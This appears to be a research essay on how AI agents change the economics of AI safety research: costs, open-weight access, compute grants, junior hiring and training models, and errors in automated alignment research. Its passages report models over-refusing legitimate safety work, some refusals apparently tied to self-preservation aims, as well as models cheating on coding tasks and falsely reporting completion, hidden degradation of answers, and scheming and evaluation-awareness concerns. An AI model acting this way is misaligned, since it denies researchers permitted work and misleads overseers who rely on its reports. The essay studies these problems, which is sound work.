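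A year of this would halve the cost of the small run but cut the cost of the large one by only 13 percent, because most of the large run's cost is for processors. Lower prices for using AI models therefore save little for researchers whose main expense is training.

The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye find that it falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A group that always uses the newest model never gets the full discount, because it keeps moving to a level of performance that has only just become available.

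Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. None of these figures measures the cost of research. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's post pointed out that open-ended work also involves retries, checking, and a person who signs off on the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Another noted that AI companies have been making losses, so investors may be paying for part of the decline in cost.

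Reading transcripts is a task where low prices already make a large difference. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that model from the Chinese company Moonshot costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A token is a word or part of a word. Having the model read 10,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, and write a 200-token verdict on each one, would cost

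$$100 \times \$2 + 2 \times \$10 = \$220$$

Grading about 10,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take a person 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. If an AI graded them instead, someone would still have to check a sample of its verdicts, but a student could afford this.

None of this lets a small group keep up with a large company. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $50,000 about every 40 seconds. Most of that money goes on products and training new models, but a thousandth of it spent on safety experiments would be about $10 million a quarter, equal to 200 of these grants. When agents get cheaper, the company can run more of them too.

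The fall in prices therefore does more to help small groups start doing safety research than to help them compete with companies. It can take a small group from running no experiments to running thirty, which may be enough if the group has a good question that nobody at a company is working on.

### Three months behind, at least

Anyone can rent an AI agent to do the work, but many projects require more than paid access to the model being studied. Paid access lets researchers send the model questions and read its replies. To examine its internal workings, or to retrain it without the owner's permission, they need its weights (also called parameters). The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

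*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures put the gap at around four months or more. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks each model can complete. With that lag, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because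 developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen.

For a lot of safety research, a few months' delay does little harm. The August agents' methods, for example, carried over from small models to larger ones. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents a lie, or whether a training method makes it less sycophantic, can learn a great deal from last summer's models.

Delay does more harm when researchers want to study something that only the most capable models do. If a new kind of deception first appeared in the strongest closed models, outsiders who needed the weights to study it might have to wait for an open model to show the same behaviour, and none might ever do so. Company staff could start at once, perhaps months before the model's release. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.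 If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, those months add to the public gap, and outsiders who depend on open weights are about five months behind its own researchers.

Free weights are also expensive to use. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, which would require 19 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $3 an hour per processor, a week of continuous use would cost nearly $9,600, so the $50,000 grant would last about five weeks. Fully retraining the model would take several times as much memory.

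### What outsiders can't get

What a small group can study therefore depends on the kind of access each project requires.

| Research | What it requires | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing how a released model behaves | Paid access | Almost anyone, within the company's usage rules |
| Retraining a small model to fix a failure | Open weights and one processor | Almost anyone |
| Looking inside the best open-weight model | Open weights and about 20 processors | A small group with a grant, for a few weeks |
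| Tracing a behaviour to the examples that caused it | The full training data | Companies, or outsiders using one of the few fully open models |
| Testing a safety method in production training | A company's own training system | Company staff and invited partners |

Training data is harder to get than weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of how its training data was put together that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has released the weights, data and training code of its national model, but such full releases are rare among the most capable models.

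Without Anthropic's help, nobody outside the company could have run the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, or the April test on Anthropic's production system. The April test produced no significant gain. Without that result, outsiders working only with small models might have gone on believing the method worked everywhere.

Even well-funded outsiders have to work around limited access to AI companies' systems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. The UK's AI Security Institute had no such internal system to test, so the team built an imitation of Claude Code, which they reverse-engineered by inspecting the requests it sends to Anthropic. They could read the full written reasoning of the Claude models but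 not of GPT-5, so they were less able to tell whether GPT-5 suspected it was being tested.

Companies also decide who gets their strongest models. In June 2026 the US government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to just over 100 trusted companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). A two-person non-profit is unlikely to be on such a list. Larger organisations can't count on access either. Kelly (2026) reported that Anthropic left the AI Security Institute out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

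### Credits and compute grants

Some schemes give outside researchers some of the resources they lack. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits for using its models, and Anthropic has given free credits for alignment research. Model use for the five agents in one small August run cost about $1,000. That amount would help a student with a first project, but wouldn't support a research group for long.

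Governments have offered more. The AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with grants of up to £1 million and free cloud computing for some projects. A £1 million grant would cover the large experiment in the table about twenty times, and applicants don't need to work at an AI company. But if agents make it easy to produce a plausible proposal with some early results, reviewers may find it harder to pick out a newcomer with a good idea.

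Free credits let researchers ask a closed model more questions, but neither credits nor computing power gives them access to its weights or training data. Researchers who rely on free credits also depend on the goodwill of the company whose product they are testing, which might make some hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

### When the model won't help

Even if a researcher has enough skill and money, the agent may refuse the task. Safety research involves writing deceptive scenarios, collecting harmful requests and training models to misbehave, which can look a lot like misuse.

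Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in the four models they tested, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 hardly at all. Refusals depended most on the aim of the research. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 objected, for example, to work that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing to the authorities. Telling a model that the research would change it made no overall difference, although the models sometimes mentioned this when refusing.

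These rates don't carry over to ordinary work, because the team chose research aims that had already produced odd behaviour and told the model running the test to look for misalignment. But models also refused two tasks in the institute's own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format some text because it described the test scenarios. It also refused to edit transcripts for an experiment on whether models can tell when they are being tested, until a researcher wrote a page of questions and answers explaining why the work was important. The pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with that explanation.

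An experienced researcher can write such a page, or knows which other model to try. Someone new to the field might conclude that the project was improper and give up. But the tested models date from 2025, and newer models don't refuse all such work. In the August study, Opus 4.8 spent days training other models not to deceive or seek power. The refusals by auditing agents in *ANCHOR* suggest that models still refuse mainly when they have to play a malicious role.

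Companies also add their own restrictions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier language models. A passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives pretraining pipelines, distributed training and chip design as examples. At first users couldn't see the restriction. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings.

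For a researcher, a hidden restriction is much worse than a refusal. If an agent's experiment fails, its user needs to know whether the idea was bad or the agent had been restricted. After a public outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It told Fortune that it would instead send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and make the switch visible. Opus 4.8 is the model behind the August results, so a safety researcher whose request gets flagged can still do a lot.

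Nobody has published how often the restriction affects safety work. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Fortune, but safety researchers are such a small group that the estimate doesn't show how much it would affect them. If they sent one in every 10,000 requests, Anthropic could flag all of their requests and still stay within its estimate. Much safety research uses small models and involves none of the listed examples. The projects most at risk are probably those that train larger models from scratch, which few small groups can afford anyway.

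Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued on X for the opposite restriction, in which the company with the best model agrees not to use it for frontier AI development and everyone else has access to it. Otherwise the company's own staff presumably get more help from the model than outsiders. The counterargument is that any outsider, including a careless competitor, could describe its work as safety research, and a company can't easily check whether that's true. Vetting researchers one by one would help established organisations more than newcomers.

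Researchers can get around most of this by using open-weight models, because they can train the refusals out. The model that Skye and Eam's agent repaired had been altered in this way.

### Have newcomers' results been taken up?

If AI has already opened safety research to more people and smaller organisations, other researchers should now be using AI-assisted findings from newcomers or very small teams. Clear cases are hard to find. Skye and Eam's 12-hour project on a single server is perhaps the closest, but there is no sign yet that another laboratory has adopted the method.

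This is weak evidence that AI has failed to help. Agents able to run such a project are less than a year old, and researchers often need longer than that to test and build on each other's work. Many authors also don't record how much of a paper an agent did, so a paper that a newcomer completed with an agent's help may look like any other.

Examples of small groups using what large companies have built are easier to find. Anthropic released its auditing tool, Petri, as open source, and Souly and colleagues, a team of five, turned it into a more realistic test. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to compare transcripts from the two versions, it picked theirs as less test-like 74 percent of the time. Tools like this save outsiders months of engineering, but they also make people more likely to study the failures the tools' makers had in mind.

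AI may also help newcomers enter the field without increasing the number of small organisations. A student who produces a good result with a few hundred dollars' worth of agents can show it to employers, and one of the large companies, which have the most money and the best models, might then hire the student.

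## Are jobs shifting to senior researchers, and who would replace them?

Companies have less reason to hire that student if their senior researchers can give the same work to agents. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about who AI safety organisations needed. The interviewees described a field with plenty of talented newcomers and too few experienced people to supervise them.

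### What employers told MATS

A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations often hold back from hiring even when they have the money. They prefer people who can set their own research agenda and need little supervision. Because a bad hire takes up so much of a senior researcher's time, organisations give more weight to recommendations from colleagues they trust than to interviews or even publications.

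Interviewees also reported that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors. An experienced engineer notices when an agent's code is badly designed and tells it what to change. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with research taste who could direct AI systems.

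Technical organisations still wanted Iterators most, though a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. In a later comment, MATS added that the big AI companies wanted something closer to a mix of the two, or Iterators with exceptional research taste.

One interviewer spoke to everyone and wrote up general impressions, rarely reporting how many people held each view. MATS also raises money to train researchers, so it benefits if people believe well-prepared researchers are scarce. MATS hasn't checked how well the predictions from its 2024 interviews held up. But the interviews predate the agents of 2026, so the change could easily arrive sooner than employers expected.

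The Claude Code study only partly supports the claim about seniors, because users with an intermediate grasp of the task did almost as well as experts. A junior researcher can reach that level long before becoming senior. But the study couldn't detect code that works today and needs rewriting in six months, which is what the hiring managers complained about.

Some jobs at the big AI companies favour experienced people for a different reason, which is that nobody can practise the work outside those companies. These jobs involve putting safety methods into products, which means, for example, reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding. The companies mostly fill them with engineers they already employ.

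### Applicants and places in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a count of junior and senior vacancies in AI safety. The best figures for 2026 come from training programmes, a common way into the field.

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for its summer programme. AI screening and scoring reduced them to 804, mentors ranked 189 of those, and 126 received offers, or 5.7 percent of applicants. Of those who received offers, 107 had applied for the empirical track, which fits the continuing demand for Iterators. But people could choose several tracks, and three quarters of all applicants had chosen the empirical one.

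MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 1,296 for the previous cohort, but the application may have become easier to finish. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant to the previous cohort reports spending 22 hours on the application, 13 of them on questions from particular mentors. In summer 2026, applicants chose mentors only after MATS had cut the pool to 804. Applications also rose at the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, 35 percent more than in 2025.

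MATS has added mentors faster than it has added places for fellows. In its *Summer 2025* cohort, 98 fellows worked with 57 mentors. Its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so the number of fellows per mentor fell from 1.7 to 1.2. MATS also turned away about half of the 115 people who offered to mentor in 2025. These figures don't quite fit the idea that the field has nobody to supervise juniors, but mentoring a fellow for ten or twelve weeks is a much smaller commitment than employing one.

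Most people who get a place seem to find work in the field. MATS reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kidd gave an earlier figure of 80 percent for pre-2025 alumni while raising funds for MATS. The drop could be an early sign of a harder job market, or the newest alumni may still be looking for work. LASR Labs, a London programme, reports 90 percent for AI safety and security. These are the programmes' own numbers, and none separates junior jobs from senior ones.

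Anthropic runs a fellowship that began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. In early 2026, it told applicants that it had offered full-time jobs to over 40 percent of earlier fellows. In a later listing, the figure is 25 to 50 percent. That range could include cohorts that did better than before as well as worse, so it doesn't show that juniors' chances are falling. The programme has also started to take fellows who work on capabilities.

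MATS offers fellows in its summer 2027 programme a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, Anthropic's fellows get about $65,000 over four months, plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing and other research expenses. In both programmes, computing and other research expenses roughly double the cost of each junior researcher, which makes it much harder for productivity gains to create jobs.

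Automation might also change whom the programmes select. MATS (2026) found in three cohorts that scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. It recommends giving the test less weight, which would help applicants with good judgement who never learned to program. But most of the people who got in had done well on the test, and in a group where everyone can code, differences in coding skill may not predict much even if the skill matters a great deal.

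### The shortage of managers and founders

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, argue that the worst shortage is of people for non-research roles. They expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven programmes for other roles to train around 300. In their experience, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A vacancy for a programme manager, a founder's chief of staff or a similar generalist may attract hundreds of applicants, but often no more than five meet the core requirements.

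Those research fellowships are very large compared with the field. If the field had 1,200 technical researchers in 2025, the highest of the earlier estimates, and grows by 26 percent a year, it would add about 310 jobs in a year, or one for every seven fellows. The true odds are better than this because some fellows work on policy, many attend two or three programmes in a row, and some jobs open up when people leave the field. Even so, there must be far more trained juniors than junior jobs.

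Kairos and Constellation made this argument while announcing a new programme for generalists, and based it on their own hiring and about 30 conversations with senior people. But others had noticed the shortage earlier. In 2024 interviews by yams and colleagues, organisations with 10 to 30 staff already wanted Amplifiers more than Iterators. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd described finding more Amplifiers as the easiest available gain in building the field.

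Kidd also thinks a lack of founders, field-builders and grantmakers explains why the job market is so elite. If so, employers would be turning away good juniors even without coding agents, and the remedy would be more organisations, since one new founder might create five junior jobs. Agents could weaken this argument, though, because a founder may now prefer to start with two people and a computing budget.

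The number of generalist jobs is also unclear. Kairos and Constellation estimate that existing programmes lead to only five to ten hires of field-building generalists a year. Even if these roles are very hard to fill, there may be far too few of them for 2,000 research fellows.

### Young workers in other fields

If AI is already replacing junior researchers, similar changes should be visible in larger occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for such changes in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

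Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups. It rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore employ

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers in exposed jobs showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

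Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with tasks they still do themselves, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The MATS interviewees described a similar pattern.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that these facts are descriptive and don't show how much of the gap AI caused. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. These findings count against two popular alternative explanations. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute,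 reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

Findings from France and Canada are less clear. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs where AI can do little. A weak economy can hurt young people in much the same way as AI, since worried employers stop hiring before they dismiss people.

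### Why a small field might be different

The American payroll sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees. Most technical safety organisations are about that small, so they are very unlike the typical employer in the sample. The field is also so small that one grant can change employment more than a new AI model does.

Grants change the reasons for hiring, too. A law firm hires juniors because it expects to earn money from them, but a foundation may pay for a junior researcher so that the field has more senior researchers in five years, even if an agent could do this year's work for less. MATS, which gets much of its money from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has moved from two cohorts a year to three. A business that saw its entry-level work disappearing would expand its trainee programme only if it expected the trainees to become valuable later.

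But funders can change their minds quickly. If two or three of them followed Africa's advice to stop paying for the capacity to implement experiments, many junior posts could disappear in a single grant round. The safety teams at the large AI companies aren't funded by grants. They have the best agents and can compare the costs of a junior researcher and more computing, so their hiring will probably look more like the rest of the technology industry's.

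### How juniors pay for their training

Employers have always had a reason to avoid training people, because a rival can hire them away afterwards. Garicano's *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, describes how firms address this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. For example, a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has much less to offer in exchange for training.

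A junior safety researcher might learn what makes an experiment worth running while cleaning datasets and running experiments for a senior researcher. Agents now do most of that work.

Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. The result depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above Euler's number, $e \approx 2.72$, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

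A simplified version shows where $e$ comes from. Suppose apprentices are unpaid, but can leave at any time and earn the full value of what they know. Work that AI can do is worth nothing, because AI does it for free. A trained person produces $Y$ a year, and everyone discounts the future at rate $r$ a year.

An apprentice with $s$ years of training left will stay only if finishing is worth at least as much as leaving now. Finishing leads to an income of $Y$, but only after $s$ years, so it is worth the same as an income of $Ye^{-rs}$ starting today. The senior therefore has to hold back some knowledge, so that the apprentice never produces more than $Ye^{-rs}$ a year. Over $T$ years of training, the senior's total gain in today's money is

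$$\int_0^T e^{-rt}\, Y e^{-r(T-t)}\, dt = Y\,T\,e^{-rT}$$

This is largest when $T = 1/r$. With training of that length, the apprentice starts by producing $Y/e$, or about 37 percent of what a trained person produces. If AI can already do work worth more than that, the apprentice must start at a higher level, and the senior has less knowledge left to exchange for labour. If the ratio $R$ is below $e$, training lasts only $\ln(R)/r$ years. The table uses a discount rate of 20 percent.

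| Trained person's output compared with a novice who just beats AI | Years of training | Senior's gain, in years of a trained person's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 times or more | 5.0 | 1.84 |
| 2 times | 3.5 | 1.73 |
| 1.5 times | 2.0 | 1.35 |
| 1.2 times | 0.9 | 0.76 |

The gain falls slowly at first and then fast. If a senior gives up the equivalent of one year of a trained person's output to train someone, the training stops being worthwhile once the ratio drops below about 1.3.

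AI can also help sustain training by making the trained person more productive. If it raises $Y$ by half, a ratio of 1.5 gives the senior the equivalent of 2.03 years of the old output, more than the 1.84 from before AI. Training is guaranteed to remain profitable when the ratio is above $e$, but it can survive at lower ratios. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the two effects.

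The ratio probably varies a lot within safety research. It may be close to 1 for finding methods that raise a trusted score, where agents gained nothing from experienced researchers' ideas. A good researcher still adds a great deal on open questions without a score, but a novice may need a long period of funded training to become useful on them.

The remedies Rayo discusses include grants, loans and a period of lower pay after training. Safety research already has grants, and MATS pays its fellows' stipends and housing, so their work doesn't have to cover those costs. Mentors still give up time, and in the model they would lose interest once agents could do what the fellows do for them. The number of MATS mentors has grown, which suggests this hasn't happened yet. Some probably mentor to recruit, and others to help the field grow.

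Poaching also matters less when a charity funds the training. A small non-profit that trains someone for two years and then loses them to Google DeepMind has made a poor investment, but the charity funding it may see the move as a success.

### Learning from the best people

Even if junior jobs survive, juniors could learn less in them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a workforce in which juniors pick up the skills of whoever they work with and later pass them on. In the model, more juniors want to work with the best experts than those experts can take. Juniors have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so all they can offer a top expert in exchange for a place is their labor.

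Suppose ten leading researchers each work with four juniors. Agents then do half of the juniors' tasks, so each leading researcher keeps only two. The other 20 juniors go to less able researchers, who can now find the help they need to run a project. The same number of juniors have jobs, and the field produces more this year. But only 20 juniors now learn from the leading researchers, down from 40, and these juniors will be the next generation of mentors. In Ide's model, this can permanently slow growth and leave people worse off overall.

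The effect reverses if agents save the leading researchers enough time. If each of them can run three projects with two juniors on each, 60 juniors in total learn from them. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first case better, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go. There are only anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

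For safety research, the outcome depends on how senior researchers spend the time that agents save them. The MATS interviewees described supervision as the main limit on hiring. Senior researchers who no longer have to write code could spend some of that time supervising juniors. If they spend it checking agents' work instead, juniors may get even less attention than before.

### What people learn when AI does the work

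Both models assume that people learn by working. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when AI does some of that work. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to all of them. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

The people with the assistant scored 50 percent on average, and those without it scored 67 percent. They finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The score gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and explain why. People who hand their coding to agents need that skill more than the ability to write code.

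Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Anthropic, where they did the study, published the results for each way of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it debug and check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
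| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the engineers who had no AI. But the groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who ask good questions may be better learners with or without an assistant.

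The trial lasted little more than an hour and tested knowledge of one library. Its AI assistant only answered questions, while today's agents can complete the whole task alone, which makes it even easier for the user to learn nothing. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial on research judgement, which takes years to develop and can't be measured by a 25-minute quiz. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that juniors who produce good work with AI are learning to do it themselves.

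AI can also help with teaching. The Slow Panic's *The Apprenticeship Cliff* describes a randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests next steps to human tutors, such as asking a guiding question. Students whose tutors had it were more likely to master the topic, and the gains were largest for students of lower-rated tutors. If something similar worked in research, a mid-level researcher could mentor almost as well as a leading one, which would ease the shortage of supervisors and the problem in Ide's model. But the result may not carry over, because research mentors, unlike school tutors, often don't know the right answer.

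Juniors might also learn judgement faster by directing agents. A graduate student used to see the results of perhaps two or three projects a year. With agents, a student could run a small experiment every week, predict each result, and quickly find out which hunches were wrong, learning from far more examples than seniors did. This seems plausible where results come back fast and mean what they appear to mean. It would work less well for learning to judge whether an experiment is worth doing, because an agent can deliver many tidy results that answer an unimportant question, and the student would still need someone to point that out.

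### Whether to enter the field

All of this matters much less if AI takes over technical safety research before today's juniors become senior. Some people in the field conclude that newcomers should soon stop training for it. In their view, if an AI system will be inventing and testing safety methods within a year, training a person to do it is mostly wasted effort. There might be a few jobs managing large numbers of AI agents, but they would go to veterans. A newcomer could do more good by working on policy, or on making sure that companies use the safety methods AI systems develop.

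The argument depends on how long training takes. Suppose there is a chance $p$ each year that AI ends the need for new human researchers. Someone who trains for $n$ full years can then expect to do useful research for

$$\frac{(1-p)^{n+1}}{p} \text{ years}$$

With a 10 percent chance each year, one year of training leads to about 8.1 useful years, and five years of training to 5.3. With a 20 percent chance, the figures are 3.2 and 1.3. At 40 percent, even one year of training leads to less than one useful year. People about to start a long PhD purely to prepare for safety research should therefore be the first to reconsider. A machine learning engineer who needs six months to switch can ignore all but the shortest forecasts.

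This calculation leaves out any useful work people do while they are still learning. It also assumes human research will end all at once, when agents are more likely to take over one task after another. Someone who enters the field to run experiments may find two years later that the job has become building tests, and whether they can make that change depends on what the first job taught them.

Kairos and Constellation take a position between the two. They think extra researchers now add less than they used to, especially outside the top tenth, and that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. But they would redirect newcomers to management, communication and founding organisations rather than turn them away. They also argue that motivated juniors learn fast enough to be worth training even if less than three years remain. This argument seems more convincing for work like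 running a conference than for setting a research agenda.

MATS is hedging in a similar way. With its first autumn cohort in 2026, it added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field, alongside its research tracks. Kidd has also described plans for a one-to-two-year residency, which makes sense only if human researchers will still be useful after it ends.

For a funder, training new researchers is cheap insurance for the field. At MATS's 2027 rates, stipends and computing for a cohort of 120 come to about $5.2 million, before housing and staff. If AI progress stalls in 2028 and the field has trained nobody since 2026, it will lack experienced people for years, however much money it spends. If progress continues, the funder will have lost a few million dollars. The budget doesn't include the risk to the fellows, who may each spend a year or two preparing for a job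 that disappears.

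## Does automated research contain errors that reviewers miss?

Whether that job disappears depends partly on how much of the agents' research people still have to check and whether checking works. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that checking may not work, because even agents that are trying to help could produce a large body of alignment research that looks convincing, survives careful review, and leads a company to deploy a dangerous system.

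They set aside the risk that agents sabotage the research on purpose. Their argument applies even if no agent is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

### From experiments to a safety assessment

Before a company deploys a new generation of agents, someone has to estimate how likely the agents are to be scheming, and automated alignment research is meant to produce that estimate. Bowkis and colleagues call it an overall safety assessment. It has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that among many systems given an estimate of 1 percent, about one in a hundred should turn out to be scheming. Agents that pass then help to assess the next generation, so one bad assessment can corrupt later ones.

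The second premise is that such an assessment depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, where people make systematic errors in judging the result. One such task is deciding how much an experiment reveals about the real danger. Researchers can't give an AI system the chance to do serious harm, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. Suppose a model answers honestly in 99 percent of tests. Someone still has to judge whether it would be honest when it could gain a great deal by lying, and the tests may provide little evidence about that.

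Combining many results into a single probability is also hard to supervise, because experiments often share assumptions, methods and datasets, so their results aren't independent.

If both premises are right, safety assessments will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether humans or agents do the research. The case against automation depends on a third premise, that agents make these errors harder to find.

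### Why agents' mistakes could be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons. The first is that companies train models partly on human approval, which penalises only the mistakes people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers would notice 50 of them. Training then removes 45 of those 50 and none of the rest. The agent now makes 55 errors, but reviewers find only five, down from 50, so they will think its research has improved far more than it has.

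Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could also recognize a test from details a human reviewer would never check.

The other three reasons are about scale and difficulty. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they may repeat each other's mistakes. Agents produce so much research that reviewers may rush, and links between studies become harder to trace. And research on AI systems far more capable than people may eventually depend on arguments that people can't follow.

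Current models make errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29 percent of samples. But they acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, so the third premise is mostly a forecast. Some parts of it are better supported than others. Researchers can already measure whether copies of a model make the same mistakes, but nobody can yet test how people would cope with arguments they can't understand.

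The problem would grow if agents also designed the measures they try to improve, because a flaw in a widely used measure affects every study that relies on it, rather than just one result.

### When mistakes come to light too late

Other sciences make many mistakes and recover. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 found no sign of it, and physicists abandoned the idea after Einstein published his theory of special relativity in 1905. The correction took decades, but the delay did no serious harm.

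This process works less well where experiments are harder to interpret. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), large replication projects reproduced 36 percent of the results they tested in psychology and 61 percent in experimental economics.

Alignment researchers might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after a misaligned system is deployed. If that system is capable enough, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the assessment has to be right the first time.

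This applies more to the final decision about a very capable system than to ordinary research. Researchers can learn from failures in weaker models with little harm, as Anthropic did when one of the April agents' methods made no significant difference in its production system. But it is hard to know which lessons will still hold when the next system is more capable than the people assessing it.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for hard-to-supervise tasks without relying on human approval. One is to train them on a similar task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that they also get better at designing new tests. But people can confirm that the skill has carried over only if they can judge the new tests.

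The alternative is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. Two agents might debate a safety assessment until a person only has to judge one narrow point. Experts will still disagree on some of these points, and no existing method combines the answers well when their uncertainties are related.

### The research people can check

Carlsmith reached a more hopeful conclusion a year earlier. He mostly rejects the second premise, at least for the work needed to build the first safe automated researchers. He expects that work to consist largely of experiments, which people can evaluate like other normal science. At this stage, people also only have to evaluate research as good as that of the best human experts, not superhuman research.

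Carlsmith points out that people usually judge work such as a string theory textbook both by reading it and by looking at who wrote it and how. When a trusted colleague presents a result, people have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. They know less about an AI agent's motives, so they have to examine its work more closely.

Automated empirical research could help researchers evaluate conceptual work. Agents could run many experiments on ways of supervising AI, or study what goes on inside models to learn when to trust them. Researchers could then apply the best techniques to conceptual work.

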